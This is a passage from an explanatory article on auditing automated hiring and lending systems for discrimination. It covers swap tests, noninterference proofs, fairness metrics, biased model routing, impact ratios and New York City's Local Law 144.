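| Program | Approves | Chance of guessing the group | Fairness spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | Everyone except group 0 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Score only | Scores of 8 or more | 0.10 | 0.0 |
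| Mixed | Scores of 8 or more in groups 6 to 9, and 6 or more in the other groups | 0.12 | 0.2 |

In the mixed program, the group matters only for scores of 6 and 7. These make up 20% of all scores, which gives a spread of 0.2. When Teuber and Beckert raised the share of applicants with these scores to 30%, the spread rose to 0.3.

The column on guessing connects the measure to anonymity. It gives the probability that someone who sees an applicant's score and decision can name the applicant's group in one try, if all groups are equally large. A blind guess among ten groups is right 10% of the time. The score-only program doesn't improve on that, and the group-only program doubles it, mainly because any rejected applicant must come from group 0. If V is this probability and n is the number of groups, the spread is:

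S = n × V − 1

With two groups, this rearranges to V = (1 + S)/2, which is also the formula for an observer's best chance of guessing which name was on a file.

The groups have to count as equally large, because otherwise an observer's success at guessing an applicant's group from the system's decision would be a poor measure of discrimination. Suppose 98% of applicants belong to a majority, and the system advances 97% of them and nobody from the minority. The observer should still guess "majority" every time, even after a rejection, and will be right 98% of the time. The observer would do just as well if the system treated everyone equally. Security researchers can accept this, since a secret that is easy to guess is insecure whatever the program does. But discrimination against a small group is no more acceptable than discrimination against a large one, so an auditor needs a measure that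 doesn't depend on group size, as fairness spread doesn't.

With two groups and a deterministic system, the spread equals the flip rate in a swap test whose files are representative of real applicants. With more groups, the two can differ widely. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and only 9 include group 0. An auditor who compared random pairs of groups would therefore find a flip rate of 20% for the group-only program, although its spread is 1.0.

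If attribute and file are independent, the gap between two groups' overall rates is also never greater than the spread, S. The gap can be much smaller, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the rates but not in the spread. The system that advances high scorers from group A and low scorers from group B has a gap of 0 and a spread of 1.

### A proof about German wage tax

A swap test covers only the files the auditor submits, but someone with access to the code can sometimes prove noninterference for all files at once.

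Teuber and Beckert did this for the German government's published program for calculating wage tax, which employers must deduct from salaries. The program also calculates Germany's church tax, so the employee's religion is an input. A programming error could therefore let religion affect the wage tax as well.

Such an error would be hard to find by reading the code. The program has about 1,500 lines of Java and reuses many of its intermediate variables, and the official flowcharts fill 26 pages. Exhaustive testing is impossible. The program has 35 inputs, and 21 of them can be any integer. If these are ordinary 32-bit integers, they alone have more than 10²⁰⁰ possible combinations.

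Teuber and Beckert instead used Joana, a tool that analyzes how information can flow through a program without running it. They ran a fully automatic analysis of the versions for 2015 to 2023 and report that none contained a flow from religion to wage tax. This result shows that two employees who differ only in religion owe the same wage tax, whatever their other inputs are. It does not show that members of different religions pay the same amount on average, since their incomes may differ.

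The tax program also shows that noninterference differs from removing the attribute from the inputs. A program may read an attribute and use it for a separate purpose, or the attribute's effects may cancel out. Teuber and Beckert wrote a deliberately confusing hiring program that subtracts 360 from some applicants' scores based on gender and race, then adds it back in a roundabout way. The final score is always experience × (college rank + experience), with each of those inputs ranging from 1 to 5, so neither gender nor race affects the decision. A reviewer who searched the code for the word "race" would probably have raised a false alarm. Teuber and Beckert's tools apply to ordinary program code, and proofs about neural networks require other methods.

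### Permitted exceptions and a withdrawn rule

Sometimes a decision may justifiably depend on a protected attribute to a limited extent. Beckert and colleagues give the example of a lender who considers whether a borrower will retire before repaying a loan. The borrower's age then affects the decision, so noninterference fails. Even a well-designed password checker violates noninterference, since rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. Security researchers deal with this by specifying exactly which information a program may reveal, which they call declassification. Similarly, a rule could let the lender consider whether the loan ends before the borrower retires, but nothing else about the borrower's age. Beckert and colleagues recommend settling such exceptions before anyone writes the program, so that a tool can check the code against them.

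Teuber and Beckert proposed a general rule for exceptions. Someone first sorts every combination of attribute and file into classes. If two applicants have the same file and fall into the same class, the system must give them the same decision, even if they belong to different groups. Writing R for the function that assigns the classes, the rule is:

R(a, u) = R(b, u) implies f(a, u) = f(b, u)

A 2025 corrigendum withdrew the claim that, if attribute and file are independent, a system that follows this rule satisfies demographic parity within each class. The correction came after Marco Favier sent in a counterexample.

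In the counterexample, groups A and B are equally large, and the file contains a single entry, "yes" or "no", which are equally common in each group. The program follows the entry for applicants in class 0 and does the opposite for applicants in class 1.

| Group | Entry | Class | What the program does | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | Follows the entry | Accept |
| A | No | 1 | Reverses the entry | Accept |
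| B | Yes | 1 | Reverses the entry | Reject |
| B | No | 0 | Follows the entry | Reject |

The program accepts everyone in group A and rejects everyone in group B, yet it follows the rule. Changing an applicant's group while keeping the entry the same always moves the applicant into the other class, so the rule never applies to any matched pair.

Sorting people into classes can destroy independence, which the original proof did not account for. For example, "yes" can be equally common in groups A and B among all applicants, even though in class 0 every member of group A has a "yes" and every member of group B has a "no".

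Less contrived classes can have the same effect. Teuber and Beckert illustrated their rule with the mixed loan program, in which groups 6 to 9 are the older applicants. One class contains older applicants with a score of 6 or 7, who are the permitted exception, and the other contains everyone else. The program follows the rule, but parity fails within the second class. Younger applicants in that class can have any of the ten scores, and the lender approves five of those scores, or 50%. Older applicants in that class can have only eight scores, because 6 and 7 belong to the exception, and the lender approves three of the eight, or 37.5%.

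An auditor who wants to permit exceptions can still require equal decisions for matched pairs within a class. But this no longer guarantees anything about approval rates, so the auditor has to measure those separately. The auditor must also count the matched pairs that remain within the classes, because a provider that draws up its own classes could leave none, as in Favier's example.

Classes based only on the file would restore the guarantee but allow no exceptions. Two applicants with the same file would always be in the same class, so the rule would be ordinary noninterference. If attribute and file are independent, parity would then hold within each class. *Fairness in AI* (2024) calls this conditional statistical parity, which means that groups have equal rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. It works for an exception based on, say, years of experience, but the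 lender's exception depends on age itself.

The corrigendum does not affect the results on ordinary noninterference or fairness spread, so an auditor can still use the spread to measure an exception. In the mixed program, the entire spread of 0.2 comes from scores of 6 and 7. If the auditor accepts the exception for those scores, the remaining spread is 0. However, the published 2024 version of Teuber and Beckert's conference paper still contains the withdrawn claim.

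### Treating similar people similarly

Noninterference compares only people with identical files. A system could satisfy it and still treat two people very differently because of a trivial difference in their qualifications. Individual fairness, the usual name for Dwork and colleagues' definition based on distances, covers every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the list of outcome probabilities for person x, D is the total variation distance, and d(x, y) is the distance assigned between people x and y.

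Suppose we set the distance between two loan applicants at one tenth of the difference in their scores, regardless of group. The score-only program has a fairness spread of 0, but it is not individually fair. Applicants with scores of 7 and 8 are 0.1 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points, but the program rejects the first and approves the second. Any program with a sharp cutoff has this problem. A lender could satisfy the condition by making each applicant's probability of approval one tenth of their score, so that a 7 has a 70% chance and an 8 has an 80% chance.

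Individual fairness also limits the gap in approval rates between groups. For two groups of equal size, the limit is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by matching each member of one group with a different member of the other. This is called the earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues prove that no individually fair system can produce a larger gap, and that some individually fair system reaches the limit if no two people are more than 1 apart.

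For example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 3 to 10 in group A and from 1 to 8 in group B. We can match each member of group A with someone in group B who scored two points less, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. The lender who approves each person with probability equal to a tenth of their score approves 65% of group A and 45% of group B, and this 20-point gap is the maximum possible. If both groups had the same distribution of scores, the earthmover distance would be 0 and the approval rates would have to be equal. Teuber and Beckert's result also derives parity from equal treatment and identical distributions of files.

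Dwork and colleagues describe several ways a system can satisfy parity and still be unfair. In one, which they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, a company deliberately selects unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will later seem to justify discrimination. The system that advances high scorers from group A and low scorers from group B would have this effect if higher scores meant better candidates. Noninterference and individual fairness both rule out that system, provided that people with the same score count as alike.

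The two conditions can also conflict. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, one group steers its most talented students toward engineering and its less talented students toward finance, and the other group does the reverse. An employer who wants talented people and selects finance graduates from both groups will choose the less talented members of the first group. This employer satisfies noninterference but makes the mistake because it ignores group membership. A distance based on talent would place an engineer from the first group close to a financier from the second, and far from an engineer from the second. To treat applicants according to that distance, the employer would have to consider their group, which a swap test would count as discrimination.

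Someone has to choose the distances, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying them one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They expect machine learning could help set distances within a group, but that comparisons between groups may require human insight and knowledge of the field. A swap test needs only one such judgment, that people with the same file are equally suitable whatever their group.

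The extra work lets a regulator use distances to express permitted exceptions. It could decide that a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who want the same 20-year loan are 0.3 apart. Their chances of approval could then differ by at most 30 percentage points. Under Teuber and Beckert's rule, the two borrowers would be in different classes, so the lender could approve every 30-year-old and reject every 60-year-old. The limit on the gap between groups also remains valid, because Dwork and colleagues' theorem does not require the distance to ignore the protected attribute.

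## Why does a limited observer help anonymity but weaken an audit?

An exchange proof concerns what an observer can tell, and the observer has opposite roles in anonymity and auditing. At the cryptographers' dinner, the observer is an opponent whom Chaum's protocol is designed to stop from learning which diner paid, so anything that narrows the observer's view helps the diners. If they said nothing, their anonymity would be perfect. An auditor, by contrast, is supposed to learn how a system treats two groups, and a narrower view makes the auditor more likely to miss discrimination.

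The two observers also start out knowing different things. Proofs of anonymity usually assume that the observer knows exactly how the system works and is trying to learn a secret about a person. The auditor in a swap test wrote the name on the application, so they already know which group it signals, but they don't know how the system works.

This difference is easy to miss because the core definitions of privacy and nondiscrimination have the same mathematical form, as Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) show in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*. Noninterference corresponds to the absence of disparate treatment, and statistical independence between a secret and an output corresponds to the absence of disparate impact. But discrimination is about how someone acts toward people, while privacy is often about what an observer knows. An output can depend on a secret without revealing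 anything about it to an observer who doesn't know about the dependence. An auditor is in this position before an audit. Datta and colleagues warn that "privacy can hide discrimination" and conclude that neither kind of definition can replace the other.

Limiting what the decision-maker knows can still protect applicants. An employer who never learns an applicant's race will find it harder to discriminate by race. But withholding information can also backfire. Datta and colleagues cite a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr suggesting that employers who could not ask about criminal records used race as a substitute.

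### What if the observer sees everything that affects the applicant?

A defender of the exchange proof could reply that indistinguishability is sufficient for fairness if the view is broad enough. Suppose the view contains the applicant's file and everything the system does that affects the applicant. If two groups are indistinguishable in this view, people with the same file have the same chance of every outcome that matters to them. Any remaining difference stays inside the system and harms nobody, like the 360 points that Teuber and Beckert's hiring program subtracts and then adds back.

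This reply is correct, but it changes the observer's role to standing in for the applicant. The proof then establishes equal treatment because the observer's view contains all of the applicant's treatment. A view that contains only decisions leaves some of that treatment out. Even adding the files may not be enough, because someone still has to list everything that affects an applicant.

That list can be hard to write. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) discusses college admissions, where the important outcome may be whether a student gets into at least one college rather than a particular one. An offer may also be of little use without financial aid. An auditor who sees only one college's admission decisions doesn't see the other colleges' decisions or the aid. In hiring, a low score might make no difference to today's application but count against the applicant next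 year if the employer keeps it.

The wording of a rejection can matter too, since one applicant may learn what to improve while another gets a single curt sentence. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five language models 80 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details. Each scenario stated a decision for the model to explain. The explanations in each pair differed in length by about 30 words on average. This average doesn't show that any group got worse explanations, because it ignores the direction of each difference, and changing a name to another from the same group might alter the wording just as much. Veldanda also compared the direction of the differences and found no uniform pattern of harm, with different groups at a disadvantage in different ways. An auditor who sees only decisions would miss cases where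 two people receive the same decision but different treatment.

### Richer and poorer views

One view is richer than another if someone could compute the second from the first. For example, if a system advances everyone with a score above 0.5, a list of scores is richer than a list of decisions. The total variation distance between two groups is never larger in the poorer view than in the richer one.

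To prove this, let P(v) and Q(v) be the probabilities of outcome v in the richer view for groups a and b. Let K(w | v) be the probability that v becomes outcome w in the poorer view. If this step involves no randomness, K is always 0 or 1. K must be the same for both groups.

1. The probability of w is Σ K(w | v) × P(v) for group a and Σ K(w | v) × Q(v) for group b, with both sums running over v. The difference between them is Σ K(w | v) × [P(v) − Q(v)].
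2. Some of the terms in this sum may be positive and others negative, and these partly cancel. The absolute value of the sum is therefore at most Σ K(w | v) × |P(v) − Q(v)|.
3. Add this up over all w. Every v has to become some w, so for each v the values of K(w | v) add up to 1 and drop out. What remains is Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|.
4. Halve both sides. The left side is the distance in the poorer view, and the right side is the distance in the richer view:

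D(poorer) ≤ D(richer)

If the distance is 0 in the richer view, it is also 0 in the poorer one. Datta and colleagues describe a use of this in data cleaning. If someone alters records until they are independent of a protected attribute, anything computed from those records alone is also independent of it.

Results that are equal to a limited observer may be unequal to one who sees more, because of the cancellation in step 2. Suppose a system advances half of the applicants in each group, and the two groups' files are equally good. It refers 10% of group A and 60% of group B to a human reviewer, who always makes the same decision the system would have made but takes two weeks. Everyone else hears back within a day.

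| Outcome | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Advance within a day | 45% | 20% |
| Advance after two weeks | 5% | 30% |
| Reject within a day | 45% | 20% |
| Reject after two weeks | 5% | 30% |

An auditor who sees only decisions finds 50% in both groups and a distance of 0. An auditor who also sees waiting times finds a difference of 25 percentage points in each row and a distance of 0.5. A member of group B could lose the job because of the delay if the employer fills it in the first week.

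The provider could bring the distance back to 0 by no longer telling the auditor how long each decision took. In an anonymity system, hiding the timing of messages is a real improvement. In this audit, hiding decision times would make an exchange proof possible without changing anything for the applicants.

An auditor who sees only the decisions can still use the inequality. If the decisions differ by 0.2, the distance in any richer view is at least 0.2. The auditor can therefore detect discrimination but can't rule it out.

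Suppose a model gives equal scores to both applications in every matched pair, and a recruiter then reads each score together with the applicant's name. If the recruiter responds to the name, K differs between the groups, so the condition on K fails and decisions can be unequal despite the equal scores. An audit of the scores therefore covers only steps that use nothing but the scores.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a paper on judging predictions about individuals, examines whether a tester can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes generated according to a model's predictions. It defines four levels of access for the tester. At the two most stringent levels, the tester can request the prediction for any individual or read the model's code. More access makes the guarantee stronger because the model has to withstand a better-informed tester.

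### Two fair models and an unfair router

An exchange proof also depends on the scheduler. Garcia and colleagues require it to be admissible, meaning it can act only on what the adversary can observe. As they point out, anyone who builds a protocol "has to implement a scheduler as well", so admissibility is an assumption about the builder, which in hiring is the provider.

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 in groups A and B, and the provider runs two versions of its screening model. The old version advances the 60% of applicants who score 5 or more, and the new version advances the 40% who score 7 or more. Neither version uses the applicant's group, so both pass every swap test.

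The provider also has a router, a component that chooses which version handles each application. If the router sends group A to the old version and group B to the new one, 60% of group A and 40% of group B advance. Applicants with a score of 5 or 6 then advance only if they belong to group A.

More generally, let p be the share of group A that goes to the old version, and q the share of group B. Group A advances at a rate of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2p. The rate for group B is 0.4 + 0.2q, so the gap is:

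0.2 × (p − q)

If a router uses neither the group nor anything correlated with it, it sends the same share of each group to the old version. Then p equals q and the gap is 0, whether that share is 10% or 90%.

The router acts like the scheduler that made the payer speak last at the cryptographers' dinner. Garcia and colleagues could rule out that scheduler because an attacker would not know who had paid. But the provider has the whole application, and often data that the auditor never sees. If the auditor assumes that the router ignores race, they assume there is no discrimination at this step, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

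Admissibility would be the wrong condition for an audit even if the provider satisfied it. It allows a router to depend on anything the auditor can observe, and an auditor who runs a swap test can see the names, so a router that depends only on names would be admissible. The right condition for an audit is that the router ignores the attribute, regardless of what the auditor can see.

The auditor can catch the unfair router by testing the whole system instead of each version separately. Matched pairs submitted through the ordinary application form would get different decisions at scores of 5 and 6, for a flip rate of 20%, and every flip would favor group A. But a fair router can also produce flips. If it sends each application to either version with equal probability, the two applications in a pair go to different versions half the time, and the flip rate is 10%. These flips favor each group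 equally often, so the auditor has to check the direction of the flips as well as their number.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that parts that are fair separately can be unfair when combined. In their main example, advertisers compete to show a person a single ad. Suppose a job advertiser bids on half of all qualified people, regardless of sex. A grocery advertiser bids on 60% of women and 20% of men, because women in this example buy more groceries, and it outbids the job advertiser whenever both bid. Qualified women then see the job ad 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5) and qualified men 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), although the job advertiser treated them alike.

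Their simplest remedy is to pick one of the advertisers at random, with the same probabilities for everyone, and only then let that advertiser decide whether to bid. This works for the same reason that a router works when it ignores the group.

Dwork and Ilvento add that a failed test of one component doesn't show that the whole system is unfair either. One version of a model might favour group A by 20 points and another might favour group B by the same amount. If a coin toss decides which version handles each application, both groups have the same chance overall, even though each version would fail a swap test.

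### Routers that respond to a proxy

A router can also create a gap without using the protected attribute. Many companies save money by sending easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that they could give some populations worse answers "without any individual decision reflecting that intent".

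In *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, Koul (2026) tested simulated routers that sort text into three tiers, with the strongest model in the top tier. The data included 37,704 sentences by learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. A router based on length sent the learner's sentence to a weaker tier than the correction 1,272 times and to a stronger tier 474 times. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, so their sentences are shorter and the router rates them as simpler.

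This effect is small. About 95% of the pairs went to the same tier, and the net shift was about 2%. A 2-point difference between p and q in the hiring example would produce a gap of only 0.4 percentage points. Routers based on grammar or reading difficulty showed a shift in the opposite direction. In a separate test on 279 questions, Koul found no significant loss of accuracy from routing. The models themselves had a larger effect. Claude Opus, the strongest of the three, answered 60% of the questions correctly in standard English, 52% in African American English and 48% in Indian English.

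A swap test that changes only the name would miss a router of this kind, because the two applications otherwise contain the same text and almost always go to the same model. The test's result is still correct, because the decision doesn't depend on the group when the file is held fixed. Any gap between groups is disparate impact.

### Who or what does the routing?

Deployed AI systems contain many components that could act as the router. None of the companies below reports routing by race or sex, but much can happen in their systems before a request reaches the model.

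Companies rarely give a new model to everyone at once. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers to most paid plans received GPT-6 Sol in the main chat feature in October, while people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan received GPT-6 Luna. Access to other new models depends on a customer's plan, region and workspace settings. Income and nationality affect which plan people buy and where they live, so a rollout by plan or region could act as a proxy for either.

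A router may also learn from its users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, from August 2025, describes a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which answers they preferred. If these behaviors vary between groups, the router could learn to treat the groups differently without anyone planning it.

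Load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, can affect a model's answers, although it isn't meant to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. A routine load-balancing change then increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% of requests to that model in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server once was likely to return to it. An auditor who sends every matched pair in one session may therefore test only one set of servers.

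At least one provider openly routes people by an estimate of a protected attribute. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the system automatically places users it estimates are under 18 in a version with stronger safeguards. This is meant to protect teenagers, and a rule against age discrimination could reasonably permit it. But the same mechanism could serve other purposes, and an auditor might not be able to trigger it. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the estimate uses signals such as the account's age and the times of day its owner is active, which would not appear in any file an auditor submits.

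People can also do the routing. If a company has one lenient reviewer who advances 60% of applicants and one strict reviewer who advances 40%, the calculation is the same as for the two model versions. A manager who gives most of group A's files to the lenient reviewer creates a gap even if both reviewers ignore the applicant's group.

### A proof that no test can succeed, and a test that found nothing

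Total variation distance, D, can also be defined in terms of tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the view, such as "Did the applicant advance?" or "Did the answer take more than a week?" D is the largest difference between the groups' rates of yes answers that any such question can produce.

A proof that D is 0 therefore covers every possible test on that view. An auditor who runs one test and finds no difference has learned about only one question, from a limited number of cases.

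Suppose every applicant in group A gets a score of 5, while applicants in group B get 1 or 9 with equal probability. An auditor who compares average scores will find 5 for group A and about 5 for group B. Yet the distance between the two score distributions is 1, because checking whether a score is exactly 5 identifies the group every time. If the system advances applicants with a score of 4 or more, everyone in group A advances and about half of group B fails.

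Cryptographers would not call a protocol anonymous just because one attacker failed to break it, since the next attacker might try something else. An auditor should be equally careful about a provider that reports one clean swap test. But even a valid proof covers only what its assumed observer can see. The provider that sends more of group B to slow human review could correctly prove that the groups are indistinguishable to anyone who sees only decisions. Likewise, a proof that both versions of a model ignore race would not show whether the router does.

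Testing can miss a real problem, as it did with the bugs at Anthropic. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, but the company's evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing bug at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If those requests were scattered at random, someone who sent 100 test requests had a 45% chance of missing the bug. Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

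## What can an auditor conclude from past decisions alone?

An auditor with the weakest access sees only a record of past decisions and each applicant's group, and cannot submit applications. The auditor can tell from this record that two groups fared differently, but not whether the decisions depended on the group.

Suppose 1,000 members of group A and 1,000 members of group B applied for jobs, with these results:

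| Group | Advanced | Rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| B | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Very different systems could have produced this table. A threshold system might score each application from 1 to 10 without using the applicant's group, then advance everyone who scores 6 or more. In this case, 50% of group A and 30% of group B score that high. A lottery system might ignore the scores and draw lots, giving each member of group A a 50% chance of advancing and each member of group B a 30% chance.

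If we change an applicant's group and keep the rest of the file fixed, the threshold system makes the same decision. In the lottery system, changing the group from A to B cuts the applicant's chance from 50% to 30%.

Even a record of a million decisions would not let this auditor tell the two systems apart, because both produce each combination of group and decision with the same probability. If each applicant is equally likely to come from either group, those probabilities are 25% for "A, advance", 25% for "A, reject", 15% for "B, advance" and 35% for "B, reject".

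The table also fits the earlier system that advances high scorers from group A and low scorers from group B, if 30% of group B score 5 or less. So the same record is compatible with a flip rate of either 0% or 100%.

### Two lenders with the same statistics

The problem remains even if the auditor learns how each decision turned out. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, study tests that use only a person's group, score and true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. They construct two scenarios in which the score uses the group in only one, yet each combination of group, score and outcome has the same probability in both.

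Let g be the borrower's group, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

In Scenario I, 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 repay. The lender knows x, a measure of the borrower's financial activity. It equals 1 for people who will repay and −1 for people who will default, plus random noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate score adds the group to this measure:

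s = x + g

In Scenario II, a borrower's chance of repaying depends only on wealth, w, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−2w)). The lender uses wealth as the score, s = w. Wealth is spread around 2 for 88% of group +1 and around −2 for 88% of group −1. For the rest of both groups, it is spread around 0.

The two scenarios produce the same statistics for the following reasons:

1. In Scenario I, members of group +1 who repay have an x of around 1, so their scores are around 2. Those who default have an x of around −1, so their scores are around 0. The result is the same 88-to-12 mixture as in Scenario II. The same reasoning works for group −1.
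2. To find the chance of repayment at each score, take the log odds, which is the logarithm of the probability of repaying divided by the probability of defaulting. In Scenario I, the group alone gives log odds of 2g, and learning x adds 2x. The total is 2g + 2x, or 2s, so a borrower with score s repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) in either group. This is the formula from Scenario II.
3. Both scenarios therefore have the same groups, the same scores within each group, and the same chance of repayment at each score. Nothing else enters the record.

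A swap would distinguish Scenario I from Scenario II. In Scenario I, a borrower with an x of 0.5 scores 1.5 in group +1 and −0.5 in group −1, so a lender who approves positive scores would approve the first application and reject the second. In Scenario II, a borrower with wealth of 1.5 scores 1.5 in either group.

An auditor who can't tell the scenarios apart may also order the wrong remedy. Hardt and colleagues propose a standard called equalized odds, which requires groups to have the same distribution of scores among people who will repay and among people who will default. In both scenarios, a lender can meet this standard by replacing s with s − g. In Scenario I, this leaves x and removes the group from the score. In Scenario II, it produces w − g, which adds the group to a score that did not depend on it.

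Adding the borrowers' files to the record may not help the auditor. As Hardt and colleagues show, the record could contain every feature, with wealth equal to financial activity plus group (w = x + g) for every borrower. A lender who uses wealth would then give each borrower in the record the same score as a lender who adds group to financial activity.

### What would tell the systems apart?

Adding each applicant's score to the record would be enough to distinguish the threshold system from the lottery. Under the threshold system, everyone with an 8 advances. Under the lottery, about half of group A applicants with an 8 advance, compared with about 30% of those in group B. The auditor would in effect be looking for matched pairs that arose naturally.

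This comparison has several weaknesses:

- The score may itself depend on the group. If the provider's software deducts two points from every member of group B, a fixed cutoff applied to the final scores will still look neutral. The auditor needs the information that went into the score.
- The record may omit something the system used. Suppose that, among applicants with a 6, 80% of group A and 40% of group B advance. The system might be using the group, or it might require a referral from an employee, which more members of group A have.
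- The groups may not overlap. If nobody in group B scored above 8, the record contains no evidence of how the system would treat someone who did.
- Two real résumés are almost never identical, so the auditor has to decide which differences to ignore.

An auditor who can submit inputs can create combinations missing from the record, such as a borrower whose wealth does not equal x + g. Someone with the code could check which of the two formulas the lender uses. An auditor with neither kind of access must rely on outside knowledge of how the system works.

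### Rate gaps and impact ratios

The table does show that group B advanced less often, by 20 percentage points. The impact ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This is well below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, whether the employer used the threshold or the lottery.

Auditors usually also check whether chance could explain the difference. They divide the gap by the typical size of a gap that would arise by chance if both groups had the same odds:

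z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall rate. Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction only about 5% of the time. In the example, p is 0.4 and z is 9.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If ten people from each group had applied, and five from one group and three from the other had advanced, the impact ratio would still be 0.6 but z would be 0.9.

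A disparity can look large by the ratio and small by the gap, or the reverse. Rates of 5% and 3% have a ratio of 0.6 but a gap of only 2 points. Rates of 95% and 77% have a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the gap is 18 points.

Past decisions concern the people who actually applied, which gives them one advantage over invented applications for measuring disparities. In an experiment in *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on Californian data predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 0.01. When the researchers estimated this gap using people from other states, their estimates were off by about 0.13 on average.

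The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC is moving to withdraw. The National Law Review reports that in July the government's regulatory agenda projected a final repeal in November 2026, effective in January 2027. Other agencies could still interpret the guidelines as before after the EEOC's repeal. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates, because liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines. The Supreme Court could still change that, as Law360's *Employment Authority* reports that a case on disparate-impact liability is headed there and may affect employment law.

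### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit centred on the impact ratio. The city council passed it in November 2021 (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 144 of 2021*, 2021), and enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers hiring and promotion tools derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics, and auditors normally work from historical data. The threshold and lottery systems would receive identical audit reports, each with an impact ratio of 0.6 for group B.

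In a December 2025 audit, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post their audits, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate.

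The department has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that the department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, whose AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect tougher investigations because the department has gained money, staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

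Even with better enforcement, the audits could miss disparities, depending on how the auditor groups the data.

### What pooling hides

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants, 4.2 million applications and 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

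Researchers at pymetrics had pooled all the applications and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but found such disparities when they examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
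|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |

Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% on Asian applicants.

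The last two rows are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications from Black applicants.

Pooling decisions across positions hides gaps that run in opposite directions, as in the system that advances only men for warehouse jobs and only women for office jobs. Pooling can also create a gap that no individual position has. Suppose one position advances 80% of each group and another advances 20% of each group. If three quarters of group A apply for the first position and three quarters of group B apply for the second, the pooled rates are 65% for group A and 35% for group B, a ratio of 0.54.

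Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors measure each position separately. They criticize the guidance for Local Law 144 because its example for vendors appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A vendor with pymetrics's results could follow that example and report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants.

The study is strong evidence of unequal outcomes, but the models used only applicants' game results, not their race. A swap test that changed an applicant's recorded race would therefore have found a flip rate of 0. The researchers also had no independent measure of how well applicants could do the job, and they note that adverse impact alone does not make an employer's conduct illegal.

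### Missing and guessed labels

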